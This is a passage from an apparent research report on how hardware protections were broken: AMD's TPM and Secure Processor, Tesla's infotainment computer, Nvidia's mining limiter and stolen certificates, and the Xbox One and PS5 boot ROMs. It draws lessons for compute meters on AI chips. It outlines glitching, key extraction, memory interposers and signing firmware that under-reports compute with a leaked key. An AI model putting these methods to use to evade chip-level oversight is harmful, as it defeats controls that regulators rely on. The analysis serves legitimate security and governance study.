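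In 2023 *faulTPM* confirmed the prediction on a Lenovo laptop and two desktop processors, covering Zen 2 and Zen 3. The TPM keeps its data in the flash chip, encrypted with keys that it calculates from a secret in the processor. One successful glitch gave the researchers enough to calculate those keys. The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the team could attack a new machine in two to three hours.

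An attacker had to glitch each processor only once. After that, anyone with the extracted value could copy the flash chip again and decrypt the TPM's current contents in about 15 minutes. An attacker could therefore do the difficult step of glitching before a laptop reached its user and come back for the data later.

AMD had tried to hide the secret even from code running on the Secure Processor. Its cryptographic hardware could encrypt data with the secret without revealing it. In Zen 2 and earlier, however, the hardware did not stop a program from using only part of a protected key. The researchers could therefore combine one unknown byte with bytes they already knew, try all 256 possible values for it, and then move on to the next byte. AMD added the missing check in Zen 3, but the attack still worked because the researchers could have the hardware perform the first step of the TPM's own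 calculation and copy the result.

Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption uses the TPM without a PIN by default, and the researchers could open a disk protected this way. Adding a short PIN made little difference. A separate TPM slows down guessing, and *faulTPM* estimates that a four-digit PIN would last three and a half days. An attacker who has extracted the TPM's contents can test about a thousand PINs a second on a graphics card, which cuts the estimate to half a second. A 20-character password would still take about two years to guess.

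In a statement to Tom's Hardware, reported in *AMD TPM Exploit*, AMD said that physical attacks were "typically outside the scope of processor architecture security mitigations" and that it was working on hardware protections for future products. Its position had hardly changed since 2021. But disk encryption exists largely to stop laptop thieves, who have physical access.

### Heated seats

Later in 2023, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues used the method on a Tesla, a product whose owners had a reason to attack it themselves. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel et al., 2023) describes their attack on the infotainment computer, which runs the car's screen and contains an AMD Zen 1 processor. Tesla had fitted heaters in the rear seats and charged $300 to switch them on. The researchers did not want to pay. Werling said "We own the car" in an interview quoted in InsideEVs'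 *Hackers Jailbreak Tesla Model 3, Unlock Free Heated Rear Seats*.

The researchers gained full control of Tesla's infotainment computer by glitching the first check in its AMD processor's boot ROM, although Tesla's software security was good by then. Its cars had fixed passwords and no code signing in 2014, but by 2023 the infotainment computer verified every stage of its start-up, from the boot ROM to the Linux file system. The researchers called it a good example of how to do this. The glitch worked even though the processor had a corrected ROM without the flaw found in 2020.

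They then changed the seat heater setting stored on a second computer, called the gateway. The glitch gave control only until the infotainment computer next restarted, but the setting remained, so an owner would have to repeat the glitch only to make further changes. Tesla told the researchers it was relieved that a single glitch did not give lasting control.

Tesla had already introduced a partial fix. Since software release 2022.44, the gateway has required a valid signature to change the seat heater setting, so controlling the infotainment computer is no longer enough. The researchers' car ran an older release without this check. Engadget reported that the exploit could also unlock the Full Self-Driving package, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the heaters.

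The researchers also copied the credentials that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The *faulTPM* method worked on these because they were stored in the firmware TPM. The credentials remained useful after the glitch's effects had ended, and could help an independent garage repair a car without Tesla's approval. Tesla did not comment on this part of the work.

The researchers concluded that locking hardware that customers already have gives people more reason to break the lock. An AI company that had bought chips and faced a limit on their use would have far more at stake than a driver who wants heated rear seats.

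### EntrySign: around the Secure Processor

All these attacks ran an outsider's code on the Secure Processor. Shen and Qin's 2026 attack did too, and it extracted keys using a firmware flaw that AMD had listed five years earlier. Two attacks disclosed in 2025 threatened the same protections without breaking into the Secure Processor.

The first, EntrySign, targets microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the main x86 cores run a program. AMD can correct a core's behaviour with a microcode patch, and the core should accept only patches that AMD has signed. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) credits five Google researchers with finding that the signature check could be made to accept other patches, and lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

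As part of the check, the processor has to compute a hash. AMD used AES-CMAC for this, which Openwall (2025) identifies as the root cause of the flaw. Unlike a proper hash function, AES-CMAC depends on a secret key. It is meant to let two parties who share the key detect whether a message has changed on the way, but anyone who knows the key can construct different data that gives the same result.

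The key was also public, because AMD had used an example key from NIST's documentation since Zen 1, according to TechSpot. But even a well-chosen key would have been a risk, since every processor had to contain it. Nvidia's TSEC had a similar weakness.

EntrySign requires administrator rights but no wiring to the chip, which makes it a model-wide break. AMD rated its severity 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that malicious microcode could defeat SEV, according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*. The administrator requirement is reassuring for a company defending its own servers, but not for a cloud customer, whose operator already has those rights.

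The flaw became public by accident in January 2025, when Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, noticed that the computer maker Asus had mentioned a fix on an update page before AMD announced anything. AMD and Google disclosed the flaw together in February, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. Google published the details and its tools on 5 March, and AMD later added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*.

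A complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, and Ubuntu warns that updating the operating system is not enough. An owner who wants to load unofficial microcode can decline the update. In SEV-SNP, however, the attestation key also depends on the microcode version, so a customer can in principle refuse to trust a processor that lacks the corrected version.

### TEE.fail: listening to the memory

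The second attack, disclosed in October 2025, reads secrets as they travel between the processor and its memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built an interposer, a device that sits between the two and records the traffic. They targeted the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area such as an SEV virtual machine. *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs are meant to give customers privacy and correct computation on servers they do not control.

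The interposer cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The interposer was also the first to work with DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

SC Media notes that Intel and AMD both encrypt the traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same in encrypted form. Someone watching the connection cannot decrypt the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and repetitions that occur while a program is using a key can reveal the key. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, stops other software on the server from reading the encrypted memory but does not hide the signals on the wires.

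The researchers extracted keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. AMD's own attestation keys were not necessarily among them, because the Secure Processor has its own memory inside the chip, which an interposer on the main memory would not obviously reach. But a customer's secrets have to pass through main memory, and the Secure Processor cannot protect them there if the encryption reveals patterns.

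SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Another low-cost interposer, Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier. It manipulates the signals to access memory that should be out of reach. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed it, Intel and AMD had responded to the team's previous attack with software fixes, but the underlying hardware was still vulnerable. Both attacks require access to the motherboard, which a server's owner has.

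TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends this kind of protection to AI chips. The researchers extracted attestation keys by attacking the server's main processor, then used them to run AI workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They did not have to break the security processor in the Nvidia chip. Nvidia's protection depends partly on the computer around the chip, so a customer who checks only the chip's attestation can be wrong about where the work is running.

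## Nvidia graphics cards: the mining limiter, the 2022 theft and the firmware lock

In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that slowed down when its owner used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This limiter, called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), is the closest commercial precedent for a control on computing use. Nvidia introduced it by choice, although the company has since called a kill switch in a chip "an open invitation for disaster". A year after the card's release, thieves stole Nvidia's source code and demanded that the company remove the limiter.

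### What the limiter looked for

At the time, Ethereum rewarded miners, people whose computers solved a puzzle by trying huge numbers of guesses. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Graphics cards are good at this work, and miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find one. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the RTX 3060's drivers, the software an operating system uses to control the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half.

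The announcement did not name the attributes. Ethereum's algorithm, Ethash, spent most of its time fetching small pieces of data from random places in a table of several gigabytes. Games rarely do that, so the limiter may have looked for this pattern.

Nvidia also sold miners a separate line of cards that could not drive a screen, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart. But it earned money whichever card a miner bought, so it had less at stake than a regulator would.

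The limiter acted only on Ethash and similar algorithms, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* pointed out. The YouTuber CryptoLeo mined other cryptocurrencies at full speed on an early card. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* estimated that the card, which had a list price of $329, could earn up to $7 a day.

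Any control that has to recognise one kind of work has this weakness. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes firmware that stops an AI chip after it has used a licensed number of clock cycles. Petrie expects this to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it would not have to tell workloads apart. A compute meter that counted all work would have the same advantage, but would lose it if the rules applied only to AI training and owners could disguise training as other work.

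### From a mistaken release to a full unlock

Nvidia told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which should have stopped miners from removing the limit just by writing a new driver.

Nvidia then released such a driver itself. Version 470.05, a test version for developers, reached the public through Microsoft's programme for testing early versions of Windows. News of the driver broke on 15 March 2021, 18 days after the card went on sale. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) recounts that rumours of a hack had been circulating for days, and that some turned out to involve a different cryptocurrency. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*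 reproduced Nvidia's statement that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

The handshake presumably worked as designed, because the driver did come from Nvidia. It could verify who had made the driver, but not whether the driver still contained the limiter. Intel's signature on BUP had the same limitation.

Nvidia withdrew driver 470.05, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* noted that copies were already on many websites. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that version 466.27 reinstated the limit. The new driver worked only on computers where it was installed, and miners who had saved a copy of 470.05 had good reason to keep using it.

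Nvidia extended the limiter to other gaming cards during 2021, and mining software developers began working around it. By early 2022 their programs could reach up to 70 per cent of a card's normal mining speed. The mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Owners only had to run the company's mining program. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* gives a speed of almost 100 million hashes a second for one version of the RTX 3080. NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to block.

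Twelve days later, NiceHash had also recovered 90 per cent of the mining speed of two cards with a newer version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp also reported that the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti, a card sold only with the limiter, got full speed from an ordinary mining program after installing a later Nvidia driver. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, which left the limiter with little purpose.

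The full unlock came a little over fourteen months after the RTX 3060 launched. It worked across the whole model, and miners could download it. Until then the limiter was still partly effective, because a card that mines at 70 per cent of its speed is less worth buying for mining. But a compute meter that missed 70 per cent of the work would not satisfy a treaty partner.

Nvidia has put at least one other restriction in its drivers. Its data-centre chips can exchange data directly, which speeds up AI training across several chips. The hardware of its RTX 4090 gaming card can do this too, but the drivers blocked it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Tiny Corp., a startup that builds AI computers, reverse-engineered the drivers and released versions without the block in June 2024.

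### The Lapsus$ intrusion

On 23 February 2022, while NiceHash and others were still working on the limiter, hackers broke into Nvidia's network. A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. The group said it had been inside for more than a week and had copied at least a terabyte of data, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*.

Nvidia confirmed much less. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, the company acknowledged that the intruder "took employee credentials and some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. Nvidia found no evidence of ransomware on its systems.

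The group first published what it said were the hashed passwords of all Nvidia employees. It also complained that Nvidia had hacked it in return and encrypted its copy of the data. Vumetric's *Hackers to NVIDIA* (2022) quotes the group's promise that its next release would include source code from the graphics driver, "Falcon, LHR, and such". Falcon is the small processor that hackers had already broken in the Nintendo Switch.

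SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on 3 March, lists other leaked files, including source code for the gaming, data-centre and AI drivers, test and simulation tools, and configuration files for two unreleased generations of Nvidia chips. One of these was Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Lapsus$ threatened to release a 250-gigabyte folder of hardware designs next and claimed to have every detail of the Falcon.

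SemiAnalysis called the theft a national security disaster, mainly because Chinese chip makers could learn from the designs. Stolen source code can also make the chips easier to attack. It contains no keys if the company handled them properly, but it saves an attacker the slow reverse engineering that Skochinsky had to do on Intel's engine. Leaked boot ROM code had already helped the researchers who glitched the Tegra X2.

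Lapsus$ demanded as ransom that Nvidia release new firmware without the limiter for all its 30-series cards, and threatened to publish the hardware folder if Nvidia refused. The group wrote that it had "decided to help mining and gaming community", in a message that Sophos reproduces. Lapsus$ later also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source "from now on and forever", according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. Nvidia did not remove the limiter.

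The group also tried to make money from the limiter. According to SemiAnalysis, it used the stolen code to build a driver without the limit, offered it for $10, then raised the price to $1 million. NiceHash released its full unlock about ten weeks after the leak. The stolen code could have helped, but mining programs had already bypassed most of the limit, and nobody has shown a connection.

A purely technical assessment of a compute meter would miss this risk. Owners who wanted a restriction gone had created a market for removing it, and the thieves attacked both the restriction and the company that maintained it.

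### Two expired certificates

The leak also contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. A certificate authority, a company that operating systems trust, issues such a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular software maker. Certificates are public and harmless, but the matching private keys must stay secret. Nvidia's private keys must have leaked too, because strangers were soon signing programs as Nvidia.

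Nvidia had used these certificates to sign Windows drivers and programs. One was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired years before the theft. Expiry normally limits the damage from a lost key, but drivers have to keep working after their certificates expire. Signers therefore usually get a timestamp from an independent service, which confirms the date of the signature. Windows can then accept a driver signed while the certificate was valid, and a thief who signs something years later cannot get a timestamp for the earlier date.

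Windows did not apply this rule to old certificates. Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, explained in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* that Windows required a timestamp only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Both of Nvidia's certificates were issued before then, one of them by only two days, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*.

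The date comes from a change to Microsoft's rules. From version 1607 of Windows 10, released in 2016, makers had to submit new drivers to Microsoft for signing. To keep existing products working, Microsoft (2016) still allowed drivers signed the old way if the computer had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, if the certificate dated from before 29 July 2015, or if Secure Boot, the PC feature that checks signatures on the software that starts Windows, was switched off.

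Another account, *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, described a narrower danger. It said that recent versions of Windows with Secure Boot required a stricter type of certificate than the stolen ones, so malicious drivers would load mainly on older systems. Microsoft's published exceptions favour the more worrying view. The third exception covers certificates of this age even on a new computer with Secure Boot on, if they came from an authority Microsoft supported.

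Drivers are valuable to criminals because they run in the kernel, where they can interfere with antivirus software. Demirkapi warned about the certificates on 3 March 2022. Within hours, another researcher, Florian Roth, was posting links to records of malware that carried Nvidia's signature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. ThreatDown says the first samples appeared one day after the leak. They included Mimikatz, which steals passwords, and copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling computers remotely. Many of the samples were ordinary programs, not drivers. The signature mostly made these programs look legitimate, and antivirus software could still recognise them.

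### How Windows blocked them

Only the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, and Windows trusts the certificate until it receives notice of the revocation. Revoking Nvidia's certificates would also have affected genuine drivers signed with the same keys. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, described this problem in an interview that appears in Vumetric's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022). He did not name Nvidia, but said that in a recent case "a certificate leaked from a giant vendor" and that revoking it could mean "everyone's devices may stop working".

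Microsoft therefore preferred to start with a blocklist of particular drivers and work towards revocation more slowly. Weston had also told administrators how to set a policy that allows only chosen Nvidia drivers. The authority eventually revoked at least one of the certificates. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* calls it "now-revoked" when describing a malicious driver, one version of which carried Nvidia's signature.

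Windows did not download new versions of the blocklist, The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reported, based on the work of a researcher named Dormann. A fully updated Windows 10 computer could be using a list from December 2019, more than two years before the Nvidia leak. Microsoft fixed this in October 2022, but cautions that the list may not block every vulnerable driver. *CVE-2025-59033*, a 2025 record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that some entries on the list may not work, which Microsoft disputes.

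So Microsoft needed months to deal with two stolen keys, even though it could send updates to the affected computers and their owners wanted the malware blocked.

### The lock on graphics-card firmware

Nvidia's graphics chips also check signatures on the firmware that runs inside them, a feature Nvidia introduced with its Maxwell generation in September 2014. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* explains that some hardware functions worked only if Nvidia had signed the firmware, which was a setback for the volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver.

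Nvidia locked its cards' firmware because dishonest sellers had been altering it to pass off cheap cards as expensive ones. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*, most fake cards disappeared once the lock was in place. The lock also stopped enthusiasts from changing the power and temperature limits in the firmware to make their cards run faster.

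In 2023, about nine years after the lock arrived, hobbyists released two tools called OMGVflash and NVFlashk, which write firmware to a card while skipping several checks. HotHardware's headline calls the lock "finally defeated", but what an owner could do depended on the card's generation:

| Generation | GeForce series | What HotHardware says the tools allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Turing | 10, 16 and 20 | Modified firmware as well as firmware from other cards |
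| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | 30 and 40 | Only firmware from other cards |

Installing another card's firmware is known as cross-flashing. An owner might install firmware from another manufacturer's more expensive model because it lets the chip draw more power. Nvidia has signed that firmware and the owner leaves it unchanged, so the signature remains valid. A GitHub reply to a question about OMGVflash said that the tool "only allows cross flashing". For the newer cards at least, the tools bypassed the rules about which firmware belongs on which card, but the chip still rejected firmware that Nvidia had not signed.

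A new program on the owner's PC bypassed those rules, so the cards evidently did not enforce them. A compute meter could fail in the same way. If Nvidia sold similar chips with and without a meter, an owner might install the unmetered model's Nvidia-signed firmware on a metered chip. To prevent this, the chip itself would have to check that the firmware was meant for it.

### If the firmware keys had leaked

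Some reports of the 2022 theft said simply that hackers had stolen Nvidia's signing certificates, which can give the impression that they could now sign anything Nvidia makes. The keys for firmware are separate from the keys for Windows drivers:

| | Driver-signing certificates | Firmware-signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| What they authorise | Drivers and programs on a Windows PC | Firmware on the graphics card |
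| What checks the signature | Windows | Hardware on the card |
| Who can withdraw trust | The certificate authority, Microsoft or the PC's administrator | Nvidia, if the hardware supports it and the owner installs the update |
| Stolen in 2022? | Yes, two of them | No public evidence |

None of the published accounts lists firmware keys among the stolen files, and Nvidia's brief statement does not settle the matter. Two other facts suggest Lapsus$ did not have them. The group demanded that Nvidia release firmware without the limiter, but if it could have signed firmware, it could have tried to make that version itself. Eighteen months after the theft, the hobbyists' tools still could not put modified firmware on the 30-series cards the group had wanted to unlock. Neither fact is conclusive, since someone who had bought a key privately would have no reason to give it to hobbyists.

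The theft of a firmware key would be much worse than what happened. Petrie notes that anyone with the key could make modified firmware appear legitimate. The owner of a metered AI chip could write firmware that reported half the true count, sign it with the stolen key, and install it on every chip that trusted that key. The owner wouldn't need a flaw in the code or a glitch, because a boot ROM that was working correctly would accept the forgery.

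A blocklist could not fix this either. Windows can receive a new list over the internet, but a chip that is starting up has only the contents of its ROM, fuses and flash memory. To withdraw a stolen key, Nvidia would first have to sign new firmware with a replacement key and install it on the chips, and then have each chip burn a fuse that rejects the old key. If a chip burned the fuse first, it would reject its existing firmware and stop working, the problem that worried Weston.

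The H100 may be able to do this. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation among the functions of a device that checks the firmware before the chip starts. But an owner using the stolen key would refuse the update.

An outside verifier could require an attestation that the chip had made the change. Whether that helped would depend on what the stolen key could sign. The verifier would see that the forged firmware did not match Nvidia's published values if an earlier program, signed with a different key, measured it. If the thief could also replace the measuring program, the replacement could report the expected values.

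A thief might not need to copy the key. Petrie points out that an employee of the chip maker could add a backdoor or modify the firmware, which would then carry a genuine signature. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that stealing one key is not enough. The same precaution could work for a meter's firmware, but Nvidia would have to let outsiders inspect code it has so far kept secret.

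## The Xbox One: a design that held for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One games console is the strongest counterexample to the breaks described so far. It went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026. Throughout that time its owners could tamper with it freely, much as the owner of a metered AI chip could. If good engineering explains why the console stayed secure for so long, a compute meter might last about as long.

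### An enemy who owns the machine

Tony Chen, who worked on Xbox security at Microsoft from 2011, explained the design at two conferences in 2019. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) reports that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that they had not managed it with the Xbox One in almost six years.

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) is the fullest written account of the talk. Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker because console makers sell the machine below cost and make their money on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business.

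The team trusted only the main chip, whose circuits were too small to alter economically. An owner could replace the flash memory, disk or main memory with a device that imitated it, so the chip had to treat all data from them as suspect. The team assumed that an attacker could reach every pin on the chip. After decrypting a game, the chip encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in main memory. Intel's engine, by comparison, had accepted an unsigned settings file from flash.

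Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than about ten games, or $600, so that most owners would find it cheaper to buy the games. It did not expect to stop attackers with a semiconductor laboratory. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group who had bought several Xboxes, scraped the chip away layer by layer and worked out where to drill to defeat its protections. They seem to have succeeded, though 3mdeb does not say which model they used. A state that wanted to defeat a compute meter could afford the same work.

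### A boot ROM built to resist glitching

AMD made the chip to Microsoft's design, and its security processor is a version of AMD's Platform Security Processor. The software that runs after the boot ROM has several separately signed layers, and its keys change from version to version. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk that revealed the break, this means an attacker who exploits one version can't decrypt or run the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not replace in this way.

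Microsoft kept the executable code small. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 19 kilobytes, which is short enough for engineers to review very thoroughly. Nobody has published a programming mistake in that code like the ones in the Tegra chips.

The engineers also prepared for glitching, which hackers had used to break the previous console, the Xbox 360. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed but second-hand account, explains that hackers had glitched the 360 through its reset pin, timing the glitch with diagnostic codes that the chip sent out as it started. The Xbox One had no usable reset pin, and a fuse turned off the diagnostic codes. Microsoft also disabled the debugging ports.

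A glitch has to hit a particular instruction, so the ROM pauses for random lengths of time to make that instruction harder to find. The CyberSec Guru counts 37 pauses, which take up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the ROM executes. The ROM also stores each instruction with extra bits that show whether it changed on the way to the processor. This check cannot catch a mistake the processor makes after the correct instruction arrives.

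Other protections limited what a successful glitch could achieve. The hardware confined each part of the ROM's code to its own area of memory, so someone who hijacked the part that reads the flash chip could not touch the rest. The ROM also passed through 13 checkpoints and restarted the console if it found a step missing or out of order.

### Two glitches in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the original 2001 Xbox, started working on the Xbox One in early 2024. According to The CyberSec Guru, he had never glitched a chip before. He presented the result, which he called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026.

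His first difficulty was telling what the ROM was doing at any given moment. TechSpot reports that he built his own measuring hardware. He used it to record small changes in the chip's power use and other faint electrical signals, which he gradually matched to stages of the start-up.

An early glitch disrupted the ROM's check of the fuse that disabled the diagnostic codes. This turned the codes back on, so Gaasedelen could follow the ROM's progress. Researchers had reached the hidden test loader in Nvidia's Tegra X2 in much the same way.

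He then found that a glitch while the processor was copying data from flash could make it jump into data he had supplied. This might have been enough on a simpler chip, but the Xbox One's memory protection confined his program. He needed another glitch, earlier in the same start-up, to make the ROM skip the step that turned the protection on. When both glitches worked, he had full control of the security processor before it checked the next program's signature.

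Semiconductor Engineering gives each glitch about a 1 per cent chance of success, so both would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took far more attempts, and some searches needed millions of restarts. The CyberSec Guru says this wore out several flash chips, and that Gaasedelen used AI extensively to write emulators in which he could rehearse attacks without the hardware.

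Once Gaasedelen had the timing, the attack usually worked within 30 minutes, similar to the average waits that Buhren and Krachenfels measured on AMD's server processors. But he had needed about two years to reach that point, while they had prepared their newest system in under four hours. Microsoft's protections made the attack much harder to discover but not much slower to repeat.

Repeating the Bliss attack takes a cheap microcontroller and a few soldered wires, according to The CyberSec Guru. That probably puts the cost per console below Microsoft's $600 target. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will turn the method into a modification chip. Even then, Bliss would be a per-chip break, because each console needs its own wiring.

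### No patch for the early consoles

Microsoft cannot fix the consoles it has sold, because the ROM is part of the silicon. Its system of changing keys does not help either, because the attacker takes control before the ROM has derived the later keys or rejected any old software. The attacker can then use the chip's cryptographic hardware to decrypt each stage that follows. Gaasedelen decrypted several stages of the console's firmware this way.

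The attack affects the 2013 Xbox One but not the later Xbox One S or X, according to Pure Xbox. Original-style consoles made after 2014 may also be safe, because The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect glitches by the end of that year. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, writes that the talk described these circuits as not fully debugged in time for the first consoles. If so, Microsoft had designed a defence against this kind of attack but had to launch without it.

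*Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X. Later models also use separate processors for security and for controlling resets. Gaasedelen suspects a glitch could defeat the detection circuits themselves, but has not shown it.

### Did anyone try?

The twelve years apply to the boot ROM, not to all of the console's software. Another Hacker News commenter describes copying games from the console with an earlier software exploit, Collateral Damage. But nobody had publicly broken the root of trust, and people disagree about how much credit Microsoft's engineers deserve for that.

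*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that the console's best defence was that few people cared enough to attack it. Microsoft also released its games for Windows, so pirates could get them there. For $19, an owner could turn on a developer mode and run homemade programs, including emulators of older consoles. Slides from the University of Waterloo also present this mode as a compromise that might delay attacks.

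This explanation is plausible but incomplete. According to the blog post, all of Microsoft's own games were on Windows, but a Hacker News commenter names *Halo 5* as an exception. Developer mode also didn't help people who wanted to cheat or play pirated games. Another commenter rejects the explanation entirely, writing that those who broke the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system - they were just outgunned". This claim is anonymous, but hackers seldom publish their failures, so a shortage of published attacks does not show that nobody tried.

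AMD's own processors contain a related security processor, and one glitch was enough to defeat its first check. The Xbox One required two glitches and far more preparation, which suggests that its engineers deserve credit for how long it held. But the Tegra X2's recovery mode lasted almost ten years despite a serious flaw, so a design's age alone is not good evidence that it is secure.

Gaasedelen's timetable allows a rough estimate of how much of the twelve years was due to the engineering. If somebody equally skilled had started in November 2013 and, with poorer tools and no AI, had needed three times as long, the break would have come around the end of 2019. On that guess, the design itself accounts for about six years, and lack of interest for much of the rest. The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction, since a team might have worked faster and Gaasedelen may have been unusually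 good.

A commenter who favoured the engineering explanation proposed the Switch 2 as a test, predicting that it would reach 2035 uncracked. The console has popular exclusive games, so lack of interest could not explain a long survival. The October 2026 jailbreak disproved the prediction as stated, but it did not break the boot ROM. The Switch 2 could therefore still show how long a well-designed root of trust lasts when many people want to break it.

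The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen no longer plays video games and hopes his work will help people preserve old software and repair consoles, for example by replacing failed storage or disc drives. He wanted neither free games nor emulators, but he enjoyed the challenge. Pure Xbox quotes him comparing it to learning how to "hunt dragons". Although Microsoft had removed some common reasons for attacking the Xbox One, the console's reputation as unhackable may have given hackers another.

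Microsoft still seems willing to give hobbyists an outlet. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a new division, Xbox Labs, as part of a move towards accepting modified games and consoles. The maker of a compute meter could not offer a determined owner the same outlet, because that owner would want to do the unreported computing that the meter is meant to prevent.

### The PlayStation 5 keys

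The PlayStation 5's boot ROM appeared to be compromised much sooner after launch than the Xbox One's. The console went on sale in 2020, and The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026) reported that somebody had published the ROM's keys on 31 December 2025. It called the keys "validated", but based this partly on a deleted post. TechSpot added that the keys were on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers and that a second member of the hacking community had vouched for them. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and noted that Sony had not commented.

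The reports also disagreed about what the keys do. TechSpot wrote that they verify the signature on the boot loader. If that is all they do, they are public keys and nobody can use them to sign new software. Tom's Hardware expected hackers to use them to decrypt and study the boot loader, which would make it easier to find flaws but would not get forged software past the signature check. An unnamed person quoted on Hacker News said that to break the console, an attacker with the ROM and the leaked values would still need secrets from the fuses or a flaw in the ROM. Even if the keys are genuine, the leak alone did not let anyone run their own code on the console.

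Some hackers had probably got further in private. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021) discussed two reported hacks of the console, one by fail0verflow, the group behind one of the 2018 Switch exploits. A reader pointed out that neither party had published details.

The first big public jailbreak came in September 2026, by a different route. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, attributes it to two flaws in how the console's software manages memory. The hacker had reported both flaws to Sony's bounty programme, learned that someone else had reported them first, and decided to release the exploit when no payment came. Parker (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy*, covered its release on 29 September under the name Relapse.

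*There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that Relapse let owners play pirated games on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60. None of these accounts says that Relapse used the leaked keys. Sony could fix the software, and it required owners to install version 14.10 to use online features. Owners who stayed offline could keep the old version and the jailbreak.

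## How long the protections lasted

AMD's Zen 3 server processors had been on sale for five months when researchers showed how to glitch them. The Xbox One's boot ROM went unbroken for more than twelve years. The table lists these two breaks and twelve others, ordered by how long each protection lasted. The only chip in the table not already described is Apple's A12, which researchers broke in June 2026.

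| Protection | First sale | First public break | Years | Access needed | Can the maker fix it? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
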